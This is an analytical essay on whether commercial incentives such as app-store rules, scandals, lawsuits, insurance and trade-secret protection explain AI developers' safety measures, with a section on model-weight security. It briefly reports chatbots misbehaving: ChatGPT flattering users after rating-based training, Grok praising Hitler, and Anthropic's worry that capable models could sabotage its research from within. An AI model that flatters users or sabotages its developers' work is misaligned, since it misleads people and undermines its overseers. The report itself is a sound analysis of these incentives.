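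In October Apple explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules against hidden or dormant features. Sherman (2026), who campaigns for legal action against the app stores, says in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that this may be empty talk because Apple's policies already prohibited such apps. The rule on hidden features could still help if it made it easier for Apple to punish a developer before anyone proved what the hidden tool did, but Apple would have to look for such features after approving an app.

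Two weeks later, investigators exposed a network of more than 400 nudify apps and websites. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reported that users could see the apps' real purpose only after installing them. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The total of more than 400 includes websites and Google Play apps, which Apple cannot remove, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

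A store probably has more power over a large AI developer than over the people behind nudify apps. An unknown developer that loses its account can open another under a different name, but xAI would give up its brand and users if it did the same with Grok. Apple's threat to xAI may therefore have been credible even though the stores failed to keep out nudify apps. Those failures do suggest that a developer faces less pressure once its app has passed review and the news coverage has stopped.

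### What the $3.9 billion estimate measures

The Tech Transparency Project reported that the 135 apps its test accounts could reach had earned $3.9 billion worldwide, according to an estimate by the analytics firm AppMagic. Apple and Google receive only a share of that money. At a commission of 30%, for example, their share would be about $1.2 billion. Sherman mistakenly described the full $3.9 billion as the two companies' combined revenue. If they had earned that much from nudify apps, they would have a very strong motive to tolerate them.

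Even that would overstate what the stores earned from undressing features. The estimate covers all of an app's revenue, including subscriptions from people who used it only for ordinary photo editing. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) pointed out that the list also includes apps that could add a bikini or lingerie but not produce a nude image.

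The apps the group found in January had earned $117 million in total, or about $1.1 million to $2.1 million each, depending on how many were in both stores. The October apps had earned far more, an average of about $29 million each, probably because the October searches picked up large, general-purpose photo and video editors that happened to lack a filter.

This makes the stores' motive for tolerating nudify apps look weaker, but popular apps with other uses are a harder problem for them. Apple loses almost nothing by removing an obscure app that only makes fake nude images. If it removed a popular video editor that can also make them, it would lose commissions and anger many innocent users, so it has more reason to negotiate with the developer, as it did over Grok.

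### Who made the stores act

Apple and Google wrote their own rules against these apps, and Apple says it has rejected many on its own initiative. But in the cases that became public, the stores acted after outsiders had drawn attention to the problem. Apple demanded a plan from xAI after complaints and news coverage. In April, Apple removed 15 nudify apps and Google removed seven after the Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg News had pointed them out. Apple announced its October rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project had asked it for comment.

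Talkie, an app from the Chinese company MiniMax that lets users chat with invented characters, followed the same pattern in November. Parents in Australia and the United States told journalists they had found sexual and abusive conversations between the characters and their children. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reported that Apple removed the app worldwide after the journalists asked Apple for comment. Google Play, where people had downloaded Talkie more than 50 million times, still offered it that week.

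These cases may give a misleading picture because apps that Apple rejects never cause a scandal, so the public mostly hears about the ones it missed. In April, Ossoff's office asked Apple how many nudify apps it had found through its own processes and how many it had acted against. Good answers would show much more about Apple's motives than a list of scandals can.

Still, the timing suggests that the stores enforce their rules much more vigorously when someone threatens to embarrass or sue them. Such pressure can protect victims of sexual images, but it does not always make products safer, because it can also protect the government. Wyden and his colleagues contrasted the stores' response to Grok with how quickly they removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

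Someone who holds the market view can count a store's fear of a lawsuit as a commercial motive, but the store is then partly passing on pressure that began with prosecutors, senators and journalists. Without them, xAI might have made its first round of changes later or not at all, and Apple might have accepted that.

### Harms that customers and reviewers cannot see

Businesses and app stores mostly punish failures that are easy to see. Anyone can check whether an app will undress people in photographs by uploading one. But a reviewer who asked a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus would need expert help to judge whether the answer was useful, and the most dangerous answers might appear only after hours of skilled jailbreaking. The Apple guidelines that Grok violated concern content that is "offensive, insensitive, upsetting", and laboratory instructions for growing a virus might not offend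 anyone.

App stores also control only one way of reaching a model. A company can connect its software to a model through an API without Apple's approval, and if Apple had removed Grok, people could still have used it in a browser.

OpenAI's 2021 list of forbidden content did not include weapons, but GPT-3 was probably too weak to help much with them, so the omission is little evidence about customer demand. The evidence from 2025 is more informative. OpenAI was already running its biological and chemical monitor in April, before there was any visible sign that customers would pay for one. When it offered classifiers to businesses six months later, it promoted them as a way to keep chatbots polite and records confidential.

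Customer demand is a good explanation for filters against insults, sexual content and leaks of private information that are roughly strong enough to stop ordinary users. Pressure from app stores helps explain some limits on sexual images and companion chatbots, especially after a scandal. Neither explains why a developer would spend months making a biological classifier hard for experts to bypass, or why it would keep one that blocks paying scientists.

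## Brand protection after chatbot scandals, and the part of lawsuits and insurers

Developers often act on an embarrassing chatbot before customers or app stores can force them to. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, more than seven years before the first safety framework.

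### Six scandals and their fixes

The table gives the time between the event that made each problem widely known and the developer's first substantial fix.

| Scandal | Trigger | First fix | Time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Tay posts racist messages | Microsoft takes it offline | Less than a day | It returned by accident a week later, and Microsoft withdrew it again |
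| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | A columnist reports that it declared its love for him | Microsoft limits conversations to five questions | 1 day | Microsoft allowed 30 questions by June |
| Google's Gemini, February 2024 | Its pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers spread online | Google stops it from generating people | About 1 day | The feature returned six months later with a new image model |
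| Character.AI, October 2024 | A mother sues over her son's death | The company announces suicide-prevention messages and other measures | Same day | It barred under-18s from open-ended chats 13 months later |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | An update makes it flatter users | OpenAI starts to withdraw the update | 3 days | The update did not return, but an older model popular for its warmth did |
| Grok, July 2025 | It praises Hitler on X | xAI deletes posts and changes its instructions | Same day | It posted Holocaust denial in November |

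Tay's failure was easy to see and to blame on Microsoft. *RealHarm*, a collection of chatbot failures by Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), includes an exchange in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that it was made up. Microsoft apologised and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Its next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion, which made another scandal less likely but the chatbot less useful.

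Bing's limit on conversation length was easy to impose and had a plausible technical basis, since Microsoft had found that long conversations could confuse the model. But users wanted longer conversations, and Microsoft began to loosen the limit after four days. The company was also improving the model, so loosening the limit was not necessarily a retreat on safety.

A developer that protects its brand against one kind of complaint can provoke another. Google's scandal came partly from tuning Gemini to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for a picture of a footballer would not see only one ethnic group. The company had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, such as historical soldiers. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

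ChatGPT's flattery shows how customers' preferences can make a model worse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Trials with users went well, and OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. Afterwards the company promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics were good.

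Four months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model involved, with GPT-5. Many subscribers missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, without the faulty April update. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Still, the episode suggests that customers can press a developer to bring back a milder form of a trait that had caused a scandal.

xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. The company had also marketed Grok as less censored than its competitors, so protecting its brand was a reason to loosen Grok's filters as well as to tighten them. xAI blamed the July posts on a code change that had been active for 16 hours. In May, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the company had promised extra checks on changes to the chatbot's instructions, but these did not prevent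 the scandal eight weeks later.

Safety frameworks deserve no credit for these fixes. Microsoft and Google had not published frameworks when their scandals happened, and Character.AI is not among the twelve developers METR counted. xAI had a draft, but it did not cover hate speech. OpenAI's framework covered persuasion until 15 April 2025, when a new version dropped the category. Ten days later, the company finished releasing the flattering update. Even the old category dealt with a model's power to change people's beliefs, which is a different danger from telling them what they want to hear.

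### Most embarrassing failures change little

Famous scandals are a biased sample, because a dramatic fix helps make an incident famous. Le Jeune and colleagues at Giskard, which sells AI testing, looked at a wider range of cases, reviewing more than 700 reports and keeping 68 conversations with credible evidence and possible harm to the organisation running the chatbot. Damage to that organisation's reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of incidents.

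Yet embarrassing failures don't always lead to a quick fix. Of the incidents, 69% led to no change in how the chatbot operated, 19% to a patch, and 12% to a complete shutdown.

The severity of the embarrassment helps explain the difference. About a fifth of the incidents that damaged a reputation had severe consequences, and the organisation often took the chatbot offline. Many of the others were odd or inaccurate answers that few people noticed. Some organisations may also have made changes without announcing them, so the 69% figure could be too high. But the sample leaves out unreported failures, which were probably even less likely to lead to a fix.

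*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger collection and reports explicit responses to AI incidents in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles, or 71%. That percentage may make responses look more common than they are, because a big scandal can produce hundreds of articles. The responses also include lawsuits and government enforcement, which may leave the product unchanged. The paper adds a category called "Avoidance & Denial" to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks, because the list had no place for organisations that evade or dispute a problem.

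Some widely publicized scandals do the developer little commercial harm. Six days after Grok praised Hitler, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The scandal did not stop the deal, but the department had presumably been negotiating for some time, so the contract does not show that it approved of xAI's response. By early 2026 Grok was editing photographs to undress people, and it got stronger limits only after pressure from Apple and several governments.

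Developers are therefore most likely to fix a failure quickly when it is offensive, easy to reproduce and clearly their own fault, and when the fix takes little work and drives away few users. Deleting an instruction or withdrawing an update takes hours, while keeping children out of a chatbot means checking users' ages and losing some users.

### Alphabet's $100 billion fall

In February 2023 Google published an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. The advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken almost two decades earlier. When the mistake became news on 8 February, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

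This well-known loss is weak evidence that investors reward safety. Microsoft had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before the fall, and Google gave a disappointing presentation of its own on the day itself. Investors may have worried mainly that Google would lose its search business to a competitor with better AI. Le Jeune and colleagues say only that the error contributed to the loss.

A company with that worry might respond by releasing AI products faster. Google opened Bard to the public in some countries six weeks later and to most of the world in May. By mid-May, Alphabet's shares were above their price before the mistake.

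During the scandal over Gemini's images, Google stopped the feature from generating people on a Thursday, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday. The fall therefore cannot have caused the change, although fear of a fall might have. OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI had no public share price to protect when their scandals broke.

Researchers try to separate an incident's effect from that of other news with event studies, which compare a company's stock return over a few days with its normal return. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examines 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value, and small companies lost proportionally more than large ones. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. Investors seem to care most about whether a product works, which fits their reaction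 to Bard's error.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at five US firms, while the wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. With so few firms, the average could largely reflect one of them. It would be the same if one firm had lost 80% and the other four 6.3% each. None of the five develops general-purpose AI, so the figure is a poor guide to what a scandal would cost OpenAI or Google.

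Event studies also need a company or index for comparison, which AI news can also affect. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a consultancy's note on shareholder lawsuits, gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel raising the share price of its competitor AMD. Suppose bad news costs a developer 8% of its value but lifts an index of its competitors by 2%. A study that treats the index as unaffected would report a loss of 10 percentage points, a quarter more than the true loss.

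Choosing which days to study is also difficult. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outsiders had analysed the model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A study of the first three days would have missed most of the reaction, while a longer one takes in more unrelated news. AI-related shares can also fall sharply without any accident, as they did here, because a competitor has released a good, cheap model.

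There is better evidence that investors worry about safety at companies that use AI. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compared US companies' returns after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, grouping the companies by their earlier ratings for environmental, social and governance practices. In the two weeks after the release, the worst-rated fifth lost 2.9% compared with what they would normally have earned, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The difference was concentrated in companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

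Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies, so they did not measure any reward for AI developers. But if investors value a bank less for handling data carelessly, the bank has a reason to pay for an AI model that does not leak data. This supports the market view of ordinary safeguards but is weak evidence about rarer dangers. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which draws on 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles, found that investors respond differently to different kinds of AI risk.

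### From a teenager's death to an age limit

A lawsuit can make a developer pay for harm that would not otherwise affect its revenue. Suppose age checks would cost a chatbot company $6 million a year, and without them its lawyers expect to lose one $20 million case every ten years. The expected cost of lawsuits is $2 million a year, which is less than the cost of the checks. If a court ruling makes such cases easier for plaintiffs to win, and the lawyers expect to lose one every two years, the expected cost rises to $10 million a year and the checks become worthwhile.

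Something like this may have happened at Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google on 22 October 2024. Her claims included negligence and supplying a defective product.

The company's response developed in stages:

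1. **22 October 2024.** On the day of the complaint, Character.AI announced messages that would direct users who mentioned suicide to a helpline, along with stricter limits on content for minors.
2. **December 2024.** Two families in Texas sued as well. The company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.
3. **25 March 2025.** It introduced weekly emails telling parents how long their child had used the app and with which characters. The emails did not include the conversations.
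4. **21 May 2025.** A federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution.
5. **29 October 2025.** Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce age checks.
6. **January 2026.** The defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms.

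The company introduced the inexpensive measures on the first day but took more than a year to introduce the one that drove users away. In the meantime, the lawsuit became more dangerous for the company because the judge did not accept a free-speech defence that could have ended much of the case before trial.

The lawsuit was one of several pressures on Character.AI. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI. In October California passed a law requiring safeguards for such chatbots, and US senators proposed banning them for minors. When Character.AI announced the age limit, it mentioned recent news reports and questions from regulators. Lawsuits, regulators and journalists might each have been enough to bring some change, and Garcia's complaint had helped attract regulators' and journalists'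 attention.

OpenAI moved faster in a similar case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days later. By then it could see how Character.AI's case was going, and could add controls without giving up its teenage users.

Garcia's case settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death or whether the company should have checked users' ages earlier. Other developers learned that such a case could survive an early challenge, but not how much they could lose at trial.

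A company that lacks a safeguard cannot always defend itself by showing that its competitors lack it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can be stricter than what is customary. It describes a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

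Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can therefore already carry legal weight. If they are right, a safety framework could matter in court even though no law requires it. A victim's lawyers could point to a competitor's framework as evidence that a precaution was affordable, or to the developer's own as evidence that it knew of the danger. No court has yet tested this argument in a case about a catastrophe. The argument also does not apply to the scandals above, since the frameworks did not cover those harms.

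### What insurers exclude and what they test

An insurer covers some of the cost of a lawsuit, which can weaken or strengthen the motive for safety. Suppose a business has a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million through its chatbot's mistakes. Without insurance, a model that halved this chance would save the business an average of $50,000 a year. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the safer model would save it nothing. If the insurer charged less for the safer model, the business would again have a financial reason to choose it.

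Tomei and colleagues cite insurance against cyberattacks as a precedent because it has encouraged companies to improve their defences. AI is harder to insure because outsiders cannot easily inspect how a model reaches its answers. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once, which an insurer would find harder to survive than a single larger claim.

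Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Because insurers don't have to use these clauses, their existence does not show how many policies in force in 2026 excluded AI losses.

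When an insurer excludes AI accidents from a policy, the business has more reason to ask for a safer model, because it would have to pay for those accidents itself. But the exclusion doesn't identify what to fix, and insurance that depends on testing is more useful for that. Armilla, which sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market, assesses an AI system before insuring against losses if its performance deteriorates. The start-up AIUC has written a standard for AI agents that combines outside tests with insurance.

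These insurance policies appear to be a small, specialised business, and they mainly cover companies that use AI. They could lead a bank, for example, to choose a more reliable chatbot, which would give developers an indirect reason to improve their models. They probably don't explain the safeguards that the leading developers had adopted by 2025, since most of those safeguards came before the policies.

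### When silence protects the brand better

A developer can also protect its brand by keeping a failure secret. Suppose admitting a problem would cost it $10 million in lost business, and being caught hiding it would cost $50 million. Secrecy is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 20%. Users discovered Grok's praise of Hitler within minutes, so it could not be hidden. They would be much less likely to notice if a biological classifier stopped working.

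Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, tried something similar after one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 and dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the crash, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. It later admitted that the report was false and paid a $500,000 fine. Cruise did not develop general-purpose AI, but its managers faced the same choice of whether to admit an embarrassing failure or stay silent and risk further harm.

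Financial filings show more broadly, though indirectly, how much companies volunteer. Listed US companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. According to the National Law Review, 38% of S&P 500 companies mention a risk to their reputation from AI, more than mention any other AI risk. They are much less willing to name an actual incident.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 publicly reported AI incidents to 21 listed companies and read the companies' filings from the year after each incident. The filings specifically mentioned only four incidents (1.3%) and referred to three more only through a legal consequence, such as an investigation. Filings that discussed incidents mostly concerned large financial losses or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported a loss of about $304 million, and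 General Motors reported one of about $478 million connected with Cruise. More severe incidents were not noticeably more likely to appear in filings, but seven cases are too few to be sure.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, asked the easier question of whether companies mentioned the general type of risk at all. They compared 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after each one. AI models classified the text, and people checked samples. In half of the incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before nor after.

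Companies' filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as wrong answers and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. To check whether this gap arose because some companies listed more risks than others, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents a thousand times. Companies would have mentioned 29% of the social harms in advance by chance, but they actually mentioned 1%.

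Fraud is an exception among the harms that involve a company's own products. For 42% of fraud incidents, companies never mentioned the relevant type of risk in their filings. Many of these incidents involved people using AI to deceive others, for example with fake celebrity endorsements in Facebook ads. Victims lose money and may be angry with the platform, but US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Such scandals can continue for years with little harm to the company.

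A company that leaves an incident out of a filing isn't necessarily hiding it. One bad answer from a chatbot is too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet, and a company may discuss the incident elsewhere. Most of the incidents were already public, since both studies relied largely on news reports. Companies have also become more open about general risks, and the share of incidents whose type went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

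Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI published unusually detailed accounts of what had gone wrong in the six scandals. The public had already seen the failures, so explaining them could only help the companies. Anthropic disclosed a hidden gap in its biological classifiers in a risk report that its framework required, and that disclosure is a better argument for frameworks than any of the fixes that followed a chatbot scandal.

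## Weight security and the protection of trade secrets

A chatbot scandal hurts a developer only if people hear about it, but stolen weights can cost it money even if the theft never becomes public, because a competitor may now have the developer's product. Developers therefore have a strong reason to guard their weights with or without a safety framework.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights contain the results of that spending, so a thief would pay only to run the model. RAND put that cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

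Trade-secret law gives developers another reason to secure their weights. Under the U.S. Code (2021), information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because others do not know it and the owner has "taken reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Federal Bar Council Quarterly (2025) applied this rule to AI models and warned that an owner who neglects such measures may lose protection. A developer that left its weights on an open server might be unable to sue whoever copied them.

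Courts may come to expect more than passwords and confidentiality agreements. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) suggests that a company offering a model to the public may have to test whether users can extract secrets, keep records of use and limit what each login can access. But some measures companies cite cost little. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, argued in a lawsuit that its terms of use were a reasonable measure because they banned attempts to extract its code.

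Trade secret law gives a developer little reason to go beyond ordinary good security. A company that took sensible precautions can keep its trade secret rights even if a foreign intelligence service defeats those precautions, though it would have trouble suing those responsible.

### OpenAI's clampdown in 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had sharply tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarised the changes. Under a system called "tenting", employees could see information only about projects OpenAI had admitted them to. Some laboratories required fingerprint scans. Internal systems had no internet access by default, and OpenAI kept parts of its infrastructure physically separate from outside networks. It also vetted staff more carefully.

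OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on ChatGPT's answers. However, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security and denied that a specific incident had prompted them. US officials had also been warning about industrial espionage. OpenAI was already using tenting in 2024 while developing its o1 model, so DeepSeek's release cannot have been the original reason for it.

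Most of these measures would not have stopped what OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing, because anyone who can use ChatGPT can collect its answers without passing a fingerprint scanner. They make more sense as protection for weights and research methods. Methods are especially hard to guard, because an engineer can remember a model's design and take it to a new employer, as RAND pointed out. Facts an employee has memorised can still be trade secrets, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*. But keeping an employee from learning a secret is easier than proving later that they passed it on.

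SiliconANGLE did not mention OpenAI's safety framework. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had updated the framework to track dangerous capabilities more systematically, but did not present it as a reason for the clampdown. This is only weak evidence that the framework played no part, because both articles retell the same Financial Times story, which was about competition with China. The framework called for stronger security around models with "High" capability, and nine days after the story OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having reached that level in biology. OpenAI may have been preparing for that release while also worrying about DeepSeek.

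The clampdown made it harder for people at OpenAI to work with other teams, and it slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing", one of them told the Financial Times. If the company accepted this mainly to keep competitors out, protecting trade secrets can justify security measures that noticeably disrupt research.

### How far a trade-secret motive goes

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The last column of this table, which is not from RAND, gives a rough judgement of whether a developer would pay for the level just to protect its own secrets.

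| Level | Attackers | Example of an added measure | Would trade secrets justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logins that require more than a password | Yes |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Keeping weights on servers and off employees' own devices | Yes |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | Mostly |
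| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Partly |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security | Probably not |

Developers still have a commercial reason to protect their weights at SL4, because a state can steal them and give them to a company at home. But SL4 reduces productivity much more than SL3 does, and at SL5 a developer has to put security ahead of keeping its product available. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

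A theft cannot cost shareholders more than the company is worth. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and the developer could reduce the annual chance of theft from 3% to 1% by spending $50 million a year. This would save the developer an average of $40 million a year, which is less than it would spend. If the developer also counted the harm to others, the saving would be $440 million a year, and the spending would clearly be worthwhile.

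A company's commercial reason to protect a model's weights may weaken as the model ages. Once better models are on sale, a competitor gains little by stealing an old one, but the old model could help a terrorist just as much as before. A company that thinks only about trade secrets might then reduce the old model's security.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the first group is right, a developer protecting its trade secrets might provide most of the weight security the public needs.

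### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers much the same attackers as RAND's SL3, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and some employees. ASL-3 also covers state programmes that attack many targets at once, but not those that single out Anthropic.

To meet the standard, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that many of them followed the practices of other security-conscious organisations. One example is two-party control, which requires an employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic had discussed this control publicly in July 2023, two months before it published its framework. The framework may have led Anthropic to apply such controls more thoroughly,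 but a company with valuable secrets could easily have adopted them without it.

Limits on outgoing data are more plausibly an effect of safety frameworks. Weights are very large files, so slowing outgoing data gives the security team more time to notice and block a theft. A terabyte takes about 17 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second but more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped to lower them until a thief could hardly avoid detection, even after breaking into much of the company's network.

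Most companies do not have a secret this large, and Anthropic considered the control more specific to weights than the others. Anthropic was trying an early form of hardware limits on output, which RAND's benchmarks do not include until SL4, a level above Anthropic's own target. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

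Karnofsky credited the policy with a concerted, company-wide effort on security. He thought it had led Anthropic to expand its security capacity faster, which he considered good. He was less sure about the emphasis on weights and outgoing data, which may have drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

He also said staff were confused about the goal. Some thought ASL-3 meant that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without limits on outgoing data. If the second group was right, Anthropic probably did not need those limits to comply with the framework, although they are the control that owes most to it.

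The framework therefore seems to have changed the focus of Anthropic's security work as well as the amount. A company worried about competitors would also want to protect its research ideas, which can fit in a document short enough to pass through any practical limit on outgoing data. Anthropic does protect other secrets, but the ASL-3 standard is about weights because a terrorist needs a working model and has little use for a training method.

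There is less evidence that the policy increased the amount of security work. Anthropic predicted in the policy that ASL-3 would require 5–10% of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2% when it activated the standard. The figure is so close to the minimum that the target might have made Anthropic hire more people. Anthropic might also have counted generously, since the figure includes "security-adjacent" roles. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that its policy had led to stronger safeguards, but its example was the misuse classifiers, not weight security.

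### The dispute over insiders

Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it activated ASL-3. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defined these as people with lasting access to systems that process model weights, or the ability to request temporary access. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

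Anthropic explained the change by pointing to the two dangers ASL-3 security was meant to address. The first was that amateurs could use a model to make weapons. This danger depends on many people getting an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought that was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much. The second danger came from models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic was mainly worried that such models might sabotage its work from within, which would not require anyone to steal them.

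Critics replied that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. They also pointed out that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own employees may not be secure against criminals, whom the standard still covered. The timing made critics suspect that Anthropic had been unable to meet the earlier wording, though they acknowledged that an innocent explanation was possible, such as temporary protections that were too costly to keep.

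Anthropic announced the change and explained it in a changelog. But staff have less reason to fear missing a standard if the company can lower it a week before it applies.

A second dispute concerned the cloud companies that sell access to Claude. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold copies of the weights in many data centres, and that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's espionage team could have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

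Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic had made no exceptions to ASL-3 for cloud deployments. He later told Habryka that the May revision dealt with the concern. Habryka took this to mean that Anthropic counted executives at cloud companies as sophisticated insiders, and estimated that the term might then cover 2,000–3,000 people instead of the 50–100 most readers had assumed. Another Anthropic employee doubted that so many people at partner companies had authorised access. Habryka considered such a theft unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He thought Anthropic had not done what it promised, but he did not think it had been especially reckless.

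Commercial motives both increased the risk of theft and gave Anthropic a reason to guard against it. Anthropic reaches more customers by selling Claude through three cloud companies, but each additional data center is another place where thieves could try to steal the weights. A company with valuable secrets also has good reason to worry about employees who might take them to a competitor. RAND called reducing the threat from insiders a key goal of SL3. Anthropic's framework thus exempted some of the people an ordinary company would most want to guard against. Anthropic still promised to improve its defences against them, and since May 2025 the need to protect trade secrets has explained those defences better than the ASL-3 standard has.

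### Developers that give their weights away

Some developers publish their weights, which shows that the trade-secret motive depends on how a company expects to make money. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights online. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Meta earned most of its money from advertising, so it could afford to give a model away. RAND excluded published models from its study because there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download.

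A developer can publish its weights and still have secrets to protect. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, but The Decoder reported that DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports and could not travel freely outside China. The reason may have been the Chinese government's own worries about technology theft. Three months after the story about its clampdown, OpenAI released classifiers as free downloads. It had little to lose by giving them away, and it kept its best models closely guarded.

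If publishing a dangerous model became good business, a safety framework might still prevent it, but the wish to protect trade secrets would not. Anthropic's policy required an ASL-3 model's safeguards to withstand expert attackers. The company acknowledged in a footnote that a model might be unable to pass this test if its weights were released, because users could easily train the safeguards away. This rule goes beyond what protecting trade secrets requires, but it has probably never cost Anthropic money, because the company earns its revenue by selling access to its models.

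### Distillation and hidden reasoning

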